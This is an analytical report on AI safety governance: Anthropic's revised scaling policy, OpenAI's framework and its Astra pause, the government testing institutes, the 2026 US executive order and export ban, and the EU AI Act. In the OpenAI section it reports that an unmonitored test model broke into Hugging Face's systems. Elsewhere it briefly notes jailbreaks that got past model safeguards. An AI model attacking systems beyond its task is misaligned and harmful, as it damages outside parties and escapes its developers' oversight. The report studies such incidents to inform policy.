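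GovAI's researchers at first disliked the revision but later came to see it more favourably. Anthropic had three options for a case in which it could not build a required safeguard. It could keep its promise and stop, which by its own reasoning would hand the lead to less careful companies. It could use the exception to that promise, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the risk from everyone else's. Or it could admit in advance that it would not stop alone, and offer more information about the risks instead. GovAI preferred the third option, partly because its researchers had never thought a pause likely. They also pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They added that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should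 campaign harder for it.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic had encouraged people to take the original promise seriously. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, collects statements by the company's employees and critics. When one critic complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, who works there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

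The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used these commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to promote voluntary policies when governments were more open to regulation. If he is right, some people took jobs or held back criticism because of a promise that Anthropic later withdrew. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this, writing that the company and many of its staff, Thomas included, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and called that poor judgement. But Thomas doubted that the policy had weakened regulation, since its purpose was to show legislators that such commitments could work.

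Hubinger answered that he had described where the lines were, not promised that they would never move. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said nobody would benefit if it stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic had always been free to amend the policy, and it published each change. These are good answers to the claim that Anthropic violated the policy's text, but they do not excuse the impression its employees gave, which brought the company trust and recruits.

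Habryka and thezvi both thought Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it was not going to follow, but that it should still face consequences for having made the promise. The change also makes Anthropic's future promises less useful, because a company's commitment can influence competitors and governments only if they expect the company to keep it. Under the old policy, a single test result could in principle halt development. Chris Painter of METR was concerned that without this mechanism, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

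### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the group of employees entitled to see unredacted reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July. In the July version, it would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. If effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, through threefold gains in both computing power and efficiency, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth, or two years' progress in one. If AI made researchers much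 faster but other obstacles slowed progress by the same amount, the threshold would not be crossed. AI could therefore take over a large part of Anthropic's research before the company had to apply the matching safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to define.

The remaining promises to delay are also narrow. Anthropic will hold back a model of this power if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the danger is contained. Anthropic would seldom have either kind of evidence, because AI companies keep their most advanced work secret. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances.

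Anthropic has kept to its new, softer commitments. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered unreleased models as well as those on sale. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one research goal in October, almost three months early. The goal was to build a system that could find ways round its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. That month Anthropic also agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR can publish its analysis, and Anthropic can remove only information in a few agreed categories, such as customer data and the design of its models. This partly answers GovAI's complaint that Anthropic was assessing its own work.

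Anthropic chose its goals because they were achievable, so meeting them does not show what it would give up for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi (October 2026), describes an exchange in which Dario Amodei offered other evidence, including the company's strict biological filters and the delayed release of its Mythos model. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, had listed the revised policy among its retreats, along with its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Thezvi accepted that Amodei's examples had been expensive, but thought that circumstances had forced Anthropic to act in several of them.

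### OpenAI's framework under pressure

GovAI had feared that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI didn't need an excuse, because the year before it had given itself the option to relax its framework. It then faced a more immediate test of its framework than Anthropic had.

In July 2026 one of OpenAI's unreleased models, which the company was testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early August OpenAI found it could not rule out that another model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, or attack those systems, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI treated this uncertainty as enough reason to act, as Anthropic had done with biology, and suspended any work on Astra that did not meet stricter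 security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The measures slowed OpenAI's work and increased its computing needs. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Moving research into more secure systems caused significant delays, and new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. In September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, in *Path to Astra*. In November, it released a specialised hacking model with the same rating, but only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity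 rating*. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its safety standards.

The framework was only part of the reason OpenAI tightened its security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra. Any company whose model had just attacked another business would have strong legal and commercial reasons to tighten its security. But OpenAI also applied its strictest controls to Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. That is hard to explain without the framework's threshold, or at least the kind of testing the framework required.

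The framework had also failed to prevent the break-in. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A capability threshold is little help if testers discover the capability only after the model has used it. In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

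So far, companies have kept their if-then commitments when that meant annoying some customers, spending a fifth more on computing for certain models or losing some weeks of training. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not expect any leading company to slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pause six months later comes closest to a counterexample, but it followed an embarrassing accident, and OpenAI could build most of the safeguards it needed within months. Karnofsky thought that meeting Anthropic's highest standards might have required a pause of years, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to meet them before any model had tested it.

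## Government institutes that test AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic decide under their own safety frameworks whether a model has become dangerous. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an institute that would test the most powerful models for the government. Members of the AI safety movement helped design and staff both institutes. Both still exist, but neither has the legal power to stop a release. The US government forced a company to withdraw its best models in June 2026, but the US institute's tests seem to have had little influence on that decision.

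### A British taskforce and an American order

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's government promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. The government chose Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, an investor, had published an essay in the Financial Times that spring calling on companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce's advisers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, but also the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser.

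In November Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department set up the American institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with a budget of $10 million, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*

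The movement was connected to this work through funding and staff. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft Biden's order. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working in Congress and federal agencies. Christiano became the US institute's head of AI safety. In Britain, Geoffrey Irving, who had led early work on RLHF for language models at OpenAI, became the institute's chief scientist. Jade Leung, who had worked at GovAI and OpenAI, became its chief technology officer.

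These links are good evidence that the movement had access to decision-makers and supplied much of the expertise, but weaker evidence that the governments would otherwise have done nothing. Sunak wanted Britain, which had recently left the EU, to be the home of global AI safety regulation, and the intelligence agencies had their own reasons to learn what the models could do. Oliver Ilott, who directed the British institute in 2024, said the "core problem for governments is one of ignorance". ChatGPT had made that ignorance clear to ministers who had never heard of the AI safety movement.

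The movement probably had more effect on what the institutes studied than on whether governments created them. Without Hogarth and Christiano, the British taskforce might have concentrated on fraud, bias or the use of AI in public services. Digital Watch records complaints that the British institute concentrated on the most advanced models and neglected everyday problems such as privacy.

### What an institute does with a model

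An institute needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and the British one has similar arrangements. Testers usually measure what the model can do in dangerous fields, such as whether it can find flaws in software or help with difficult biology. They also look for jailbreaks that get around its safeguards. They need both results to judge the risk, because a weak safeguard matters little on a model that can't do anything dangerous.

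The two institutes tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release in October 2024. They examined its biological, cyber and software abilities and found that jailbreaks could get it to give answers its safeguards should have blocked. They published their report about a month after the release, too late for anyone outside Anthropic to use it to argue for a delay.

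The testers give their findings to the developer, which can fix the problem, dispute it or release the model anyway. In two cases reported in September 2025, the developer said it had fixed the problem. OpenAI reported that the US institute had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attack using these flaws could take control of that computer, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that government testers had found a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request and escaped the company's usual detection, and that it redesigned the safeguard as a result.

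Both accounts come from the companies, which had reasons to praise a friendly partner. But the companies also had to admit that their products had been vulnerable, and their descriptions are specific enough to be credible. Someone else, perhaps a researcher or a criminal, might have found the same flaws later, so government testing in these cases mostly helped by getting them fixed sooner.

The British institute now appears to find more vulnerabilities than its American counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* examined the documents released in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one.

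Money may explain part of the difference. Transformer puts the US institute's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* put the US budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British one. Both comparisons imply Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than ten times the US institute's funding for the year.

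Britain's institute has better connections inside its government. Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. But the institute still cannot order a company to do anything. Among the early institutes, only the EU's AI Office had regulatory powers.

### From safety to security

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. That ended its reporting requirements, but the institute survived. The third summit in the series, following one in Seoul, took place in Paris that February under the name "AI Action Summit". Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety". Neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration. A year later India called its event the "AI Impact Summit".

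Days after the Paris meeting, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggested several reasons for the change of mood, including new governments, other priorities and a stronger sense of competition.

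The change from "safety" to "security" affected the movement's language more than its work. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control fit under "security" at least as well as under "safety", and most of the subjects Britain dropped belonged to the AI ethics field. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it had kept testing frontier models as it had under Biden. The 2024 Seoul summit also continued to have effects after the political mood changed. In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to create an AI security institute. LawAI (2026), a legal research group, traces that decision to a commitment the German government made in Seoul.

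Whittlestone advised safety advocates to have proposals ready for when politicians became interested again, perhaps after an AI accident or a startling new capability. Such a capability emerged in the United States in April 2026.

### What Trump signed in June 2026

That month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected partners, so they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool. The announcement alarmed the Trump administration, which had promised to leave AI companies alone, and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

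Much of the order concerns ordinary cyber defence. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He told the Department of Homeland Security to strengthen civilian government systems and help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain defensive tools. He also told prosecutors to prioritise hacking done with AI, but created no new crimes.

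The part about testing new models gave the agencies 60 days to build a scheme with these steps:

- Security agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
- The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
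- The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order's text counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news stories generally described them as coming before public release. The public might therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days.

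Developers take part voluntarily. The order also states that nothing in its section on testing authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use that section as the legal basis for requiring a licence, but they keep any powers they have under other laws.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the order leaves out two of the dangers that most worry the AI safety movement. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or that tried to escape human control, would not qualify for review unless it was also good at hacking.

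### Why the White House changed its mind

The timing strongly suggests that Mythos prompted the administration's change in policy. Before April the administration had revoked Biden's order and tried to stop states from regulating AI, but officials were drafting a review scheme within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) also names the model as part of the inspiration for the earlier draft. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq names OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a second cause. Without Mythos, another company's model would probably have caused similar alarm before long.

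After Mythos, people on both sides still lobbied hard over what form the policy would take. Trump called off the signing of an executive order in late May because he feared it would slow American companies competing with China. Observers thought David Sacks, Elon Musk and others had killed the order, according to thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Days later Trump signed nearly the same text with the review period cut to 30 days. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had pushed to give security more weight in evaluating models, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported.

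Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, called the order a fairly major win for the administration's "safety contingent". These were mostly security officials who were worried about hackers and did not need the movement to persuade them of the danger. Ball thought the order was a mistake. He asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer, and objected that researchers without security clearance would not know which models the rules covered. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety, had earlier agreed with him that the scheme in the cancelled draft was probably worse than nothing.

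Trump gave the main tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, and required them only to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. CAISI would probably have had a leading role if the earlier institution-building had been the main cause of the order. Some officials complained that a new group would duplicate CAISI's work. The institute may still have made the order easier to write. Its testers had been examining models before release since 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic were used to cooperating with them, so officials had a working example of voluntary testing to copy.

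The movement also affected the order through Anthropic. The company announced Mythos and restricted it instead of selling it quietly, which gave officials a warning and time to respond. If the movement gets credit for that warning, it also shares responsibility for building the model. The government would probably also have acted if it had learned about such abilities from a criminal attack, perhaps more forcefully, but only after the damage.

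### Ten days later, an export ban

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5, which went to approved customers, and Fable 5, a version for the public with extra safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon had found a jailbreak in Fable and that Amazon's chief executive had passed the finding to officials. The government feared that the jailbreak would give anyone the hacking ability of Mythos.

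The export ban required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that the company disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic called the jailbreak simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. Reddie points out that export law deals with goods and information that cross borders, while users abroad reach these models through computers in the United States. It is therefore unclear what counts as an export.

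Two weeks later Lutnick let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. He said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards and releases for future models (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners. Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

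CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the company took it offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the decisions to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, Sacks and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Technical evidence seems to have mattered little. The government showed that it could make AI companies give up time and revenue, which no testing institute had done. It did so without published standards, and it is not clear that the jailbreak justified the ban.

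### A voluntary scheme with a threat behind it

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the June events made the new scheme voluntary in name only, because other companies would hesitate to refuse a request after Commerce had shut down one company's models. The think tank, a progressive critic of Trump, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It objects that a president could use this power to punish enemies or favour friends, and notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic over a defence contract. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure requirements and court review.

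Companies still have a legal right to refuse. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that an executive order cannot create new penalties or licences without a law behind it. To force companies to hand over models, the government would need another power, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. De Mooy thinks the companies complied because resisting would probably have been worse for them. Sam Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers".

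The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret, so what outsiders know comes mostly from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, described a review of closed models in secure facilities, with limits on the developer's own staff using a model during the 30 days. Developers of openly available models were exempt. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a company can switch off a model it runs itself but cannot recall one that people have downloaded.

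According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. It was also unclear when the 30 days began or what happened when they ended. De Mooy accepts that the tests may need to stay secret. But export rules have long specified which encryption products and computer chips the government will examine, and rules for AI could do the same without revealing how the examination works.

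The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director controls both the standard and the decision about which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the tests. This would take time and money, but the centres already have secure buildings and staff.

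Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy. It argues that there is not yet much to hide, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the scheme's practical use is to give the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a plausible case for classifying the results, but a weaker one for hiding how many models the government has reviewed or how long it took. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration has also resisted a freedom-of-information lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, declining to produce key documents despite an agreement in September.

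Without those records, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews have led any developer to fix a flaw. They know the government has delayed releases, which is a change in conduct, but they have almost no evidence about whether the delays made anyone safer.

### The institutes lose ground

The US institute has had several setbacks this year. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. In May officials made the institute take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI. In June they told it to stop publishing assessments of models while they put the order into effect. Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

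By November the institute had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match Trump's preferred term for AI. The head of NIST was also the institute's acting director, and two former officials told AP that its staff now reported informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politicians would soften its findings to please the industry, while others hoped that closeness to the president would bring it more money. OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, has asked for a stronger institute, possibly because it would rather deal with civilian specialists than with the NSA. Bills in Congress would give the institute more money and write its duties into law.

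The British institute kept its staff and budget but lost some of its access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although American testers did get access. It was the first time the company had left the institute out. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share three more models with Britain until US officials had tested them. A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute had still been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But Britain's testing programme depended on the goodwill of foreign companies, and Britain had no legal means to insist on access when the US government intervened.

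In October Trump announced another voluntary agreement, in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors and try to keep their systems from accidentally hacking others. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do about them (Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). Trump has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He or a later president could revoke the June order as easily as he revoked Biden's. Because the framework is secret, officials could also loosen it without the public finding out.

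## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from companies that develop general-purpose AI models, test the models itself, order changes and fine companies that break the rules. The EU's AI Act calls a model "general-purpose" if it can perform a wide range of tasks, as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude can. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 without any express rules for such models. Lawmakers added rules over the next two and a half years, while safety campaigners, American technology companies and European start-ups fought over their content.

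### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, set strict conditions for "high-risk" uses in areas such as policing and education, and left most others alone. A language model with no particular purpose did not fit this scheme. If an employer used one to screen job applicants, most of the duties would fall on whoever had adapted it for that use, even if they knew little about how the developer had trained it.

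The Future of Life Institute opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, as negotiations over the draft began. Its only stated aim for the Act in the German parliament's lobby register was to regulate general-purpose models (Bundestag, *EU-KI-Gesetz*, 2024). Politico reported in late 2022 that the institute's team of three had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the Act and had won arguments against Google and Microsoft. According to NEWS.am, which relayed the article, an adviser to a centre-right member of the European Parliament found the group pragmatic and technically competent, but sometimes too worried about the technology.

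An EU law needs the agreement of the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each and drafting its compromises. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, follows the rules through successive drafts.

| Draft | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
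|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No express rules |
| Council under Slovenia, November 2021 | Outside the Act unless someone gives it a purpose the Act covers or builds it into a system the Act covers |
| Council under France, June 2022 | Some high-risk duties, because a general-purpose system could have high-risk uses |
| Council under the Czech Republic, December 2022 | Duties remain in principle, but the Commission decides the details later |
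| Parliament, June 2023 | Binding duties for "foundation models", including open-source ones |
| Final deal, December 2023 | Basic duties for most models, and heavier ones for the most powerful |

The French draft appeared five months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's release cannot be the reason general-purpose AI entered the Act. By then, the Future of Life Institute had access to lawmakers, and the drafts were changing in the way it wanted, against the wishes of much larger companies. This fits Politico's account, but nobody has published evidence that the institute supplied the French wording or persuaded the officials who wrote it.

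The gain was also fragile. Google told the Commission in June 2022 that it could accept duties to keep technical records but not a law that put most of the burden on developers. In October the American government warned of very high compliance costs, and in November Microsoft and 22 other organisations asked the Czech presidency to delete the separate section on general-purpose AI. The Council kept the section but gave the Commission 18 months after the law took effect to decide what the section would require. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, concluded in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that the companies had got what they wanted because both the Council and the Parliament had put off the question.

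### ChatGPT and the fight over foundation models

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, when the Parliament had not yet settled its own. In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Lobbyists responded at once, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* counted 67 meetings about AI between lobbyists and members of the Parliament that month, more than in any other month that year. Of the 277 such meetings reported in 2023 up to October, two-thirds were with companies and trade associations and about a tenth were with civil society groups.

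Some of the pressure for rules came from outside the safety movement. AI ethics researchers at the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and Mozilla published a brief arguing that the Act must not exempt general-purpose AI. More than 50 people and institutions signed it, according to MediaWell. Many politicians had also tried ChatGPT, and Italy had temporarily banned it over privacy concerns.

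The Parliament's position of June 2023 created a category of "foundation models", large models that other companies can adapt for many purposes. Their developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Two weeks later, executives from about 150 European companies warned in an open letter that these rules would drive AI companies and investors out of Europe. One of the letter's initiators was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. He had become an adviser to Mistral AI, a Paris start-up only a few months old.

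The governments of France, Germany and Italy took up the cause that autumn. After their officials met industry representatives in October, the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said Europe needed "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI" (Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*). In November the three governments rejected any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. The governments proposed voluntary codes of conduct instead, along with "model cards", short published descriptions of each model. This was a reversal for France, whose draft the year before had been the strictest the Council produced.

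Negotiators were running out of time because Spain's turn chairing the Council ended in December and elections to the Parliament were due the following June. The Commission offered a compromise that would apply the heavier duties only to very large models. After three days of talks, the negotiators reached a deal on 9 December that kept binding rules for general-purpose models.

### Who can take the credit or the blame

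ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, says it defeated the attempt to leave foundation models out of the Act. *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* says the group's campaign ran in November and December 2023 and drew press and public attention to the three governments' proposal. It does not name a government or negotiator who changed position as a result. The Parliament had already voted for binding rules, and its negotiators had shown they would walk out to defend them. ControlAI may have strengthened their resolve or made the governments more anxious about bad publicity, but the exemption might well have failed without the campaign.

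Wang argues instead that European start-ups weakened the rules. The thesis tries to explain why the Parliament held firm against American companies until June 2023, but negotiators made large concessions six months later. It uses process tracing to compare four drafts, from June 2022 to December 2023, with companies' position papers, records of lobbying meetings and press reports. It also uses "congruence analysis", which compares what each possible explanation predicts with what happened.

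Wang tests whether small European companies had better access to governments, used different arguments or tactics, or seemed more trustworthy. Wang rejects arguments and tactics as the explanation, because start-ups and American companies both warned that strict rules would make Europe less competitive, and both lobbied in public and in private. Wang finds more support for access. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, had 12 meetings with members of the German government between June and November 2023, one of them with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, and President Macron invited Mistral to dinner. Wang also thinks officials trusted these companies because they stood for Europe's hopes of technological independence, but admits the evidence is indirect.

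The French reversal supports Wang, since Mistral was founded after the strict draft of 2022 and before France's opposition in 2023. But American companies could reach national governments too. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained documents from the Swedish government showing that Google and Microsoft had sent member states several position papers during the final talks. Meta had sent a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of provisions. Although sending documents is not the same as having dinner with a president, it makes the start-ups' access look less exclusive.

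It is also unclear whether American lobbying had failed before June 2023. Wang sees the Parliament's position as a tougher line, while Corporate Europe Observatory sees it as a concession, because the Parliament did not treat all general-purpose AI as high-risk. By October, Microsoft was asking for rules that covered only the most capable models, which is close to what the final deal did. The start-ups and Microsoft wanted some of the same things, so comparing the outcome with what they wanted cannot show which of them caused it.

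Wang also wrongly dates ChatGPT's release to early 2022, which makes the French draft look like a response to it, and describes the computing threshold in the final deal as a speed when it is a total amount of computation. Because the thesis leaves safety groups out of its list of participants, it cannot show whether they kept the rules from becoming even weaker.

The claims of ControlAI and Wang could both be true. The final rules were weaker than the Parliament's draft but much stronger than what France, Germany and Italy had proposed in November. Start-ups could have made the rules weaker than the draft, while campaigners helped to keep them stronger than the three countries' proposal.

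The best test of the Future of Life Institute's influence is a list of demands it published in July 2023. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) asked lawmakers to create an AI Office and to put the rules in the Act itself instead of leaving them to a later decision. The final deal met both of these structural demands, although the AI Office became part of the Commission and not the separate agency they wanted. They also asked for the same duties for all general-purpose systems, compulsory outside assessment, and "know your customer" checks, in which developers would find out who was using their models and for what. These demands would have cost developers the most, and lawmakers adopted none of them in full.

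Without the movement, general-purpose AI would probably have entered the negotiations later. After ChatGPT, the Parliament would very likely have written some rules for it anyway, because many other people were asking for them. The earlier drafts gave negotiators a place in the law to put those rules and a definition to start from, which may have mattered because the talks nearly ran out of time.

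### What Articles 51 to 55 require

The final Act gives almost all developers of general-purpose models some duties. Only those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, must also test for that risk and reduce it.

- Article 51 sets out when a model counts as posing systemic risk. The law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations in total.
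- Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets that test. The developer can argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models to the list.
- Article 53 covers general-purpose models of every size. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.
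- Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.
- Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack.

Developers of open-source models escape some of the paperwork, but not if their models pose systemic risk.

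Suppose a company trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 150 billion × 10 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴

The model is 10% below the threshold. If the company then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. The company must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55, unless it can show that the model does not pose systemic risk.

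Wang treats this threshold as one of the largest concessions, because in 2023 it left out every model except GPT-4. But it was stricter than the Commission's offer that November of 10²⁶, the figure in President Biden's executive order. A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies use more computing power. Its main weakness is that computing power is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods let a company build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the model could fall below the threshold without being any safer, and the Commission would have to notice it and add it to the list.

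### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how much testing is enough. The Commission therefore asked independent experts to write a Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they are complying. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in four working groups from September 2024, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025).

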